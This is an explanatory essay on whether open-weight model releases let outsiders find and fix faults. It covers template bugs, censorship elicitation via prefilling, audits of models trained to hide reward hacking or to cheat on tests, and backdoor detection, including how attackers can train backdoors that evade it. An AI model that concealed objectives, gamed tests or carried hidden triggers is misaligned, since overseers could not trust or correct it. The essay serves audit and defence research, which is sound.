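# Whether releasing a model's weights lets people find and fix its faults

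## What an open-weight release contains, and what debugging it would take

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as examples. The companies that release such models usually keep the training data private. Supporters compare the releases with open-source software, whose users have for decades found and repaired faults that the original developers missed. Critics answer that nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and that outsiders lack the data that shaped the model's behaviour.

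A fault here means a repeatable behaviour that the developer or the user did not want, whatever its cause. Examples include stating a wrong fact, refusing to answer a harmless question, and repeating one sentence until the reply reaches its length limit. Whether outsiders can repair such faults depends on what the download contains and what debugging requires.

### Inside the download

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does two things. Its attention step lets the vector for one token take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Its feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vector it received and does not overwrite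 it. Leaving aside some rescaling, a vector *x* that enters a layer comes out as

*x* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is the output of the attention step and *m* the output of the feed-forward step. This running vector, to which every layer adds its part, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again.

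An open-weight release contains the model's weights, its vocabulary and enough code to run it. The weights are the same for every prompt. The network uses them to compute a new set of numbers for each input, called activations, which include the contents of the residual stream. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record the activations too. Researchers call this white-box access, which means being able to read and change a model's internals rather than only send prompts, as an ordinary customer does.

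The weight files for a model with 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and none of those numbers has a name or a comment explaining what it is for.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights and proceeds in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle.

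Most of the training is pretraining. The network processes text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The training program computes the loss, −log *p*, which is large when the network gave the right token a low probability, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material. Mid-training uses the same method on 100 billion more selectively chosen tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning deliberately included. Ai2 then trained on long documents for another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size. The result is a base model, which continues a text well but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

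Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Ai2 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones, such as those that reach the right result in a mathematics problem.

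Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding the research behind the recipe. A fault can enter at any of these stages, and nothing in the finished weights shows which one.

### Three degrees of access

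Outsiders can get access to a model through an API, which runs the model on the developer's computers and returns answers to prompts, or through a release of its weights. A fully open release also includes the training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

| What an outsider can do | API access | Open-weight release | Fully open release |
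|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep one fixed version for repeated tests | Only while the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Read weights and activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the weights | Only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Yes | Yes |
| Compare checkpoints from different stages | No | Sometimes a base model, seldom more | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
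| Retrain from the start on altered data | No | No | Yes, with enough money |

Checkpoints from successive stages of training are important for debugging. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists the ones used in its experiments. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, these are the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the finished assistant, and anyone can download them. Someone who has found a fault can give all four the same prompts and see where it first appears, much as a programmer tries older versions of a program to learn which release broke it. Many open-weight models are released without all of these checkpoints. Alibaba, for example, never released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues point out.

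Some releases do not fit into one column. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in the middle, because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all. The newsletter Interconnects describes the "vast majority" of the data for the 550-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra as open. Having most of the data is much better than having none, but a person tracing a fault cannot know whether its cause is in the unreleased part.

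Few well-known releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Outside that group, Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, and Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-weight family, in March. But Ai2's models are small compared with models like Nemotron 3 Ultra, so what researchers learn by searching Olmo's data may not apply to the models that most people download.

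### How programmers fix a bug

Suppose a text editor crashes whenever someone opens a file with an accented letter in its name. A user reports the crash and the steps that reproduce it. A volunteer follows the steps, watches the program run, and finds a line that reserves one byte of memory per character, although an accented letter needs two. The volunteer corrects the line and submits the change as a pull request, a proposed edit that the maintainers can accept or refuse. Automated tests check that the rest of the editor still works. The maintainers accept the edit and publish a new version, which users' computers install.

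The classic account of why this works so well is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which the programmer Eric Raymond first presented in 1997. It draws on the history of Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began and thousands of volunteers extended. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* contains the slogan that advocates still repeat, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond also gives a more careful version: with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will soon be characterised, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds objected to one detail of an earlier wording, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

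In a section added in 2000, Raymond explained the mechanism. Users who cannot see the source code report surface symptoms, omit important background, and seldom include a reliable way to reproduce the bug. Users who can see it can report that "there's a boundary problem in line nnn", and a quick look at the code is then often enough to produce a fix. Hard bugs have many possible trails from symptom to cause. If many people follow different trails at the same time, one of them will probably find an easy one, with little need to coordinate. Software researchers disagree about how well the slogan holds in practice, but the mechanism matters here because it depends on a text that tester and developer can both read.

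Each debugging step has a counterpart for a model, though some match only loosely. Reproducing a fault means measuring how often it occurs, because a model picks its tokens by chance and one prompt may trigger the fault once in twenty tries. A useful report therefore gives the prompts, the settings and the rate. Downloaded weights make faults easier to reproduce, since nobody can change them between tests.

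The comparison is weakest when it comes to locating the cause, because a model has no equivalent of the faulty line 1250 in the editor. An investigator may be looking for a part of the network, a training stage or a set of training examples. To count as the cause, any of these would have to change the behaviour when changed, as the faulty line does. Experiments would have to show how far anyone can get by examining the weights themselves.

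A repair then means altering the weights, or intervening in the activations while the model runs. It has to work on prompts the repairer never tried, and it must not damage anything else. Programmers check the second condition with test suites, but model builders rely on benchmarks, which are less sensitive. When Ettinger and colleagues assembled theirs, they enlarged some tests and dropped others because chance variation hid small differences in score. A repair that slightly harms some other ability could easily go undetected.

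Distribution differs too. People who run a downloaded model hold their own copies, which the developer cannot recall.

Once a programmer corrects a line of the text editor's code, later versions keep the correction. But when a developer trains the next model from scratch on the same data, a fault that came from the data can return unless somebody traces it to the examples responsible.

To debug an open-weight model effectively, people outside the company would therefore have to reproduce a fault, find a cause they can test by changing it, remove the fault without breaking something else, and get the fix to the people who run the model. If they can also trace the fault to the training data, they can keep it out of the next model. Complaining to the developer and waiting for the next release does not count, because customers of a closed model can do that too.

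### The case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, centred his defence of Llama on a comparison with Linux. According to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, he argued that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix, and that they would also be safer. *Open-Access AI* accepts part of this. Anyone with the weights can attack a model continuously to find weaknesses, check its answers for bias and publish the findings, while the makers of a closed model decide who may examine it and how closely.

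The same argument returned on a larger scale in the summer of 2026, when US officials were debating restrictions on open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia and Palantir. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argued that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". They also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter,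 warning of misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks but stating that it had never advocated a ban.

The letter is weak evidence about debugging, because it is a policy statement and gives no example of a fault that outsiders found and repaired. It also combines two claims that need separate support. The first is that more people will find more faults. This is plausible, but a closed model with hundreds of millions of users also has many people who could notice faults. Releasing the weights helps with finding faults by letting people test without permission and look at the activations. The critics mostly dispute the second claim, that the people who find faults will be able to fix them.

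### What counts as source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read. Critics argue that a model's weights correspond to the binary. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed this comparison in a 2017 essay. In its central passage, reproduced in Willison (2022), he writes that the source code of a neural network consists of its dataset and the outline of its architecture, and that training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

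The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that for a neural network, "the training data is the source code", so a model released without its data should be called only open-weight. Volunteers at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux made up of free software, debated a similar rule. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), drafted by Mo Zhou, would have kept models without their original training data or training program out of the system's main archive. Zhou compares a model to the text editor Emacs. The training data corresponds to the source file emacs.c, the training software to the compiler gcc, and the weights to the compiled program.

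According to the Debian rationale, a security patch to a model would be a list of changed numbers that only the original author could understand. This probably overestimates the author, who cannot read such a list either. But the author does know which data or training step changed, and publishing only the weights does not reveal that.

Nobel and colleagues apply the argument to open-source projects. They argue that a contributor cannot confidently offer an improvement without predicting its effect on the model, which requires understanding the training data and experimenting with it. They compare the weights to a cake, from which nobody can reliably recover the ingredients. For example, a chatbot may overuse the word "delve" because of formal Nigerian English in its training set, but outsiders can only make an educated guess. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also uses the cake analogy,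 points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that with open weights alone, a developer cannot test whether a model would be safer without its Reddit data, and a scientist cannot check whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training set.

The Open Source Initiative takes a milder line in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). It objects to releasing weights alone partly because this limits debugging. Without training code or checkpoints, it argues, auditors cannot tell when and where a bias entered, and outside contributions are limited to "superficial fine-tuning". However, its own definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all the data. They must release the code and describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Stefano Maffulli, then the organisation's director, defended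 this in a comment under Schneier's post, arguing that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on medical records, which nobody may lawfully publish.

Defenders of open weights reply to all of this by citing the definition of open-source software, which requires source code in the preferred form for modification. A contributor to the Initiative's forum wrote in *Training data access* that the definition must include training data if it is part of that preferred form, but that whether it is remains open to debate. These defenders say it is not. To change a finished model, developers usually train its weights further rather than edit the data and start again, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do the same.

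Ai2's practice partly supports them. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues produced a stronger reasoning model by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. Outsiders have also trained released models further without the original data. *Answering in the User's Variety* includes Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and Zephyr, which the company Hugging Face built on a model from Mistral. Nobody improves a compiled program by showing it examples of better behaviour, so the comparison with machine code understates what people can do with weights.

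Yet when the same team moved from Olmo 2 to Olmo 3, it built new datasets for every stage and trained from the beginning. Some changes require this, such as the new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and different architecture mentioned in the Debian rationale, or Marcus's model without Reddit. Few people could afford to retrain a model even if they had the data, since repeating Ai2's run would cost millions of dollars, whereas compiling Emacs costs next to nothing. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander begins by likening open weights to open-source software and ends by saying that people can use such a model "but not improve upon it". Tülu and Zephyr suggest that this is too strong, at least for modest improvements.

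Debian did not resolve the matter. One member answered Zhou with a draft, *Training data is not source code* (2025), another proposed asking only whether people can in practice make the modifications they want, and Zhou withdrew the original resolution. For debugging, the practical test is the most useful of the three proposals, though the answer may differ from fault to fault. Someone can start from the weights to make a chatbot use "delve" less often, but may need the training data to find out why it uses the word at all.

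## Finding faults with the weights in hand

A fault in a downloaded model may come from its settings or from the files used with the weights, rather than from the weights themselves. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The files include the tokenizer, the inference code that carries out the network's arithmetic, and the chat template, a short program that joins the messages of a conversation into one text with markers between them. It makes sense to check all of these before suspecting the weights, because correcting a setting or a line of a template takes very little work compared with retraining.

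### Faults in the surrounding files

Soon after Microsoft released Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, some users saw stray markers at the end of its answers. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recalls seeing them a few days before Unsloth (2025), a company that makes fine-tuning software, explained the cause. The tokenizer's configuration named the wrong marker as the end of an answer, so programs running the model stopped only at the marker that closes a document. The model had learned to end its replies with a different one.

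The configuration used that same document marker for padding, which fills short training examples up to a common length. Fine-tuning programs leave padding out of the loss, so they left out the end marker too. A model fine-tuned this way was not trained to stop and could generate text forever. Unsloth's diagnosis is more convincing than its evidence that the corrections improved Phi-4's answers. Unsloth cites user reports and a public leaderboard where its version matched or beat Microsoft's, but it had also rearranged that version into the architecture of Meta's Llama, so the scores do not separate the effect of the fixes from the effect of that change.

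Inference code can be mathematically correct and still wrong for a particular set of weights. Google's Gemma models apply a function called GELU in their feed-forward steps. The exact version is *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A common approximation is

0.5*x*(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(*x* + 0.044715*x*³)])

Gemma's weights need an approximate function, but some code used the exact one, which gives nearly the same curve. AI Engineer (2024) describes Unsloth's correction in its notes on a talk by Daniel Han of Unsloth. Another AI Engineer summary of the talk, *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (2024), lists similar problems with Llama 3, including templates that inserted the opening marker twice.

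The repair of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, looked even more like ordinary software work. OpenAI had published Harmony, a library that formats conversations as the model requires, but most programs use a chat template instead. Unsloth (2025) formatted a conversation both ways and compared the results. The template added extra line breaks, put stray backslashes in some tool calls, and labelled the reasoning before a tool call as a final answer. Unsloth's corrected template matched Harmony's output character for character. Someone else then built on it in *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which fixes two more crashes, one caused by reading an entry from an empty list.

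Users still find such faults. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user of vLLM, a program for running models, reported that the officially recommended template made Gemma 4 drop its reasoning during tool calls. Omitting it solved the problem, though this is one person's report.

Raymond's account of open-source debugging fits these cases well. The files are short and easy to read, and anyone who reads them can predict what changing a line will do. The people who fixed the faults did not need the training data. But open release also creates some of these faults, because a downloaded model has to work in many programs that its developer did not write, while API customers use only the provider's own set-up.

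People often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, and this can introduce faults. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776, a DeepSeek model that Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese political censorship. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none of them. A tester with only the 8-bit copy might have concluded that the retraining had failed, but running the same prompts through both copies showed that the rounding had brought the refusals back. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit copy but was serving the 8-bit one to its customers. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025.

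### What the weights add to prompting

If a fault persists with correct files and settings, the investigator has to study the model itself. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers to find out what researchers do with open models besides prompting them. In the 258 papers that needed access to weights, researchers fine-tuned a model in 67%, examined its internals in 27% and compressed it in 27%. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

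The survey left out papers that only prompted an open model, so its percentages apply only to work chosen because it needed the weights. It also counts the ways researchers used models, not the faults they found. Still, some of the work it describes looked for faults in ways an API would rarely allow. In one case, researchers used a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, to design images that controlled the model's answers more than 80% of the time.

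A tester can run a local model as often as the hardware allows, which helps find rare faults. The tester can also write the opening words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The model continues the text no matter who wrote it, so an answer that already begins as a list will usually go on as one. When Rager and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's API allowed prefilling, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not. With a local model, the tester can also leave out the chat template, so that the model continues plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The tester needs the weight files to read activations or to subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's.

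### Censorship in released models

Rager and colleagues used prefilling to find topics a model refuses to discuss, without knowing them in advance. Their program starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", forces the answer to open as a list of forbidden topics, and collects up to ten entries. It then has the model write six requests about each new entry and tries them without the forced opening. If at least half fail, the entry counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round. This check is needed because a model forced to produce a list may invent entries.

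The team could measure how well this worked on Tülu 3 because Ai2 had published the safety data used to train it, which covers 36 topics. The program found 83% of them. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts. But on DeepSeek-R1-70B, asking directly did not reveal the political censorship, while the program found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, protests and human rights. The researchers also ran it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so the method requires prefilling but not access to the weights.

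Researchers noticed that DeepSeek-R1-70B usually skipped its reasoning when it refused, doing so in 96% of the refusals in a set of 300 answers. The skipped reasoning was not the cause of the refusals. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. They could not tell whether a given refusal came from deliberate training or from an accidental generalisation, and they noted that they would need the training data to find out.

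Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked whether censored models still contain the facts they withhold. They chose 90 questions on which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often gave false answers, and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Ten ordinary answers to each question from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, together contained 26% of the facts. After they fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, ten answers contained 73%. The new examples did not contain the missing facts, so the original weights must have held them, and a repair would need to restore access to those facts rather than teach them.

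Two of the best methods needed no access to the model's internals. One was to leave out the chat template, and the other was to put sixteen truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real one. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. None of the methods removed every false answer. The researchers picked questions that drew both true and false answers, so their figures do not show how often these models give false answers in general.

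Prompting also detected false answers well. The researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, on 306 pairs of examples about honesty and deception. The probes were less accurate than prompting on the larger Qwen model and about as accurate on the smaller one, but they took much less compute to run. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, added little.

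### Auditing models with planted faults

In the censorship studies, the investigators had a good idea of what they would find. To test whether auditors can find a fault that nobody has described to them, researchers plant one. The best-known example is Samuel Marks and colleagues' 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores from a training program in ways its designers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

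This shows that outsiders can uncover a concealed objective. But a score of three out of four does not measure how much the weights helped, because the teams could also learn in other ways, such as by searching training data. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later in 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* tested auditing techniques on three families of models trained to keep secrets, and found that both prompting and white-box techniques could help auditors.

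AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. The agent has the models and a set of tools but not the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. This gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

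With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text. A similar tool for prefilling reached 51.6%. Neither technique helped when the agent had to write the openings itself.

White-box tools did less well. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations they made almost no difference, and with the stronger training against confessing they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. One tool was meant to make the target more honest by changing its activations, but the target often confessed to faults it did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

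The problem was partly that the agent didn't use good evidence. In one investigation, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The planted fault was writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

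### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing misses it because nobody enters the trigger. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that auditing a model for backdoors requires the weights. It cites Anthropic's experiments on models that the company had backdoored itself, in which probes scored above 99% AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one.

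Those probes recognise a triggered input when it arrives, so they can help guard a running model, but they do not tell an auditor the trigger in advance. Their accuracy may also depend on how simple the trigger is. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors exceeded 0.94 AUROC on a well-learned backdoor triggered by a fixed marker. Detectors that read activations did worse when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer.

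Finding an unknown trigger by trial and error is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search to text the model has memorized. They prompt the model with markers from its chat template, which tends to bring out fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner then checks pieces of this text for two signs of a trigger. The model attends to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Microsoft's account of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner need not recover the exact phrase. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

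A backdoor tied to a topic may leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the idea behind the scanner with a single sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses hundreds.

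In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They tested some 24,000 candidate triggers on about 800 backdoored models they had built, ranking each trigger by how often it caused that behaviour. They always included the real trigger among the candidates, which makes the task much easier than a real audit. When they instead used gradients to construct triggers from scratch, they found generic phrases that made the model misbehave but never the real trigger. A high rank can also be meaningless. In one backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label.

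Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the fine-tuned one and calculates, for each token *t*, a score *s*ₜ for how strongly the difference acts on that token in the early layers. The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tunes:

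*z*ₜ = (*s*ₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in the clean models. The token with the highest *z*ₜ is the best guess at the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. But it did not locate the cause of the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value.

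| Method | What the defender needs besides the weights | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | Detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms | Triggers with varied responses |
| Candidate testing, Hughes and colleagues | The feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 set-ups | Models that misbehave on many inputs |
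| Weight comparison, Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Found a trigger token in 14 of 14 backdoors on two small models | Attackers who train against the method |

The weakness in the last row is serious. When Khilar added a penalty on the score while planting the backdoor, the method failed on every model tested, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. Model size may be another obstacle. Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

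Another approach is to search for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, which won the programme's two language-model rounds. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a planted response and checks whether the model continues with the same words after many harmless prompts. The method works only if the backdoor has a fixed response. Knowing the bad action does not always reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

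The blog post is therefore right that open weights make many audits possible, but a model that passes one may still have a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed how to construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a related result for a large class of feedforward networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. They do not rule out detecting a backdoor that someone planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

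## Locating the part of the network that causes a fault

Once someone can reproduce a fault, they have to find the part of the network that causes it. Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for examining networks, concedes in its essay *On optimism for interpretability* that "we don't really have" the ability to understand, edit and debug neural networks as programmers do with software. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, are trying to develop that ability.

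### Why a weight has no label

Most of a language model's weights belong to neurons, the units that make up the feed-forward step. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the incoming vector by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with 15,360 weights each, so a single weight means very little on its own.

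The best-known evidence that a single neuron may not have a single meaning came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by a Goodfire researcher who helped to study InceptionV1, cites two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

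The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn to use superposition when the features are rare.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network has a vector of two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, at equal angles around a circle:

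A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, then adds the two products and replaces a negative total with 0. If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which become 0. All three readings are right, although the vector has only two numbers. If A and B are both present, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads each of them at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. But when each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%, so these errors have little effect.

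The first number in this vector changes when any of the three features appears, so it has no single meaning. Changing a weight that multiplies this number would affect all three, so a correction to the handling of A would also disturb B and C. Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers, which have room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

### Activation patching

It is possible to find out where a network computes something without labelling any of its parts. *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples*, a Stanford student paper on image models, describes activation patching as a way of identifying which neurons, layers or attention heads a model uses for a prediction. (An attention step contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately.)

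The investigator starts with two inputs that are almost the same but lead to different outputs. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right ending. Let *d* be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The investigator runs both sentences and saves every activation from the first. Then comes a third run, on the second sentence, in which one activation, such as the output of one head at one token, is overwritten with the saved value. The effect of that activation is

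(*d*_patched − *d*_second) / (*d*_first − *d*_second)

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the swap alone restored the first answer. If *d* was 3 in the first run, −3 in the second and 1.5 after the swap, the effect is 0.75. Repeating this for each component shows where in the network the difference between the two sentences affects the answer.

For debugging, the pair would be a prompt that triggers the fault and a similar one that does not. This method tests the cause by experiment, and is the closest equivalent to commenting out a line of code and rerunning the program.

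The method can miss components that matter. Wang and colleagues traced their task to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. But when they disabled the heads that copy the right name into the answer, *d* fell by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. An investigator who tested only those heads by removal would have concluded that they hardly mattered. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed that results also depend on how the two inputs differ and how the investigator measures the change. More detailed tests also take more computation. Testing every neuron of Qwen3-32B separately would take 1.6 million runs for each token position, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

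Some faults are also hard to pair with a suitable comparison prompt. When a model names the wrong capital city, it is easy to find a similar prompt that it answers correctly, but it is harder to find a near-identical prompt for a model that is too flattering in general. A successful patch shows where a component is, but not what it computes, what else the model uses it for, or whether knowing its location helps anyone edit the model.

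### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in superposition, an investigator would like a list of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to produce one. Researchers record the activation vector *x* at one place in the model while it processes a very large amount of text, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few active features:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

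*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *f* is a list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is much longer than *x*, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. In the original design, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers fix the length of each direction at one because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

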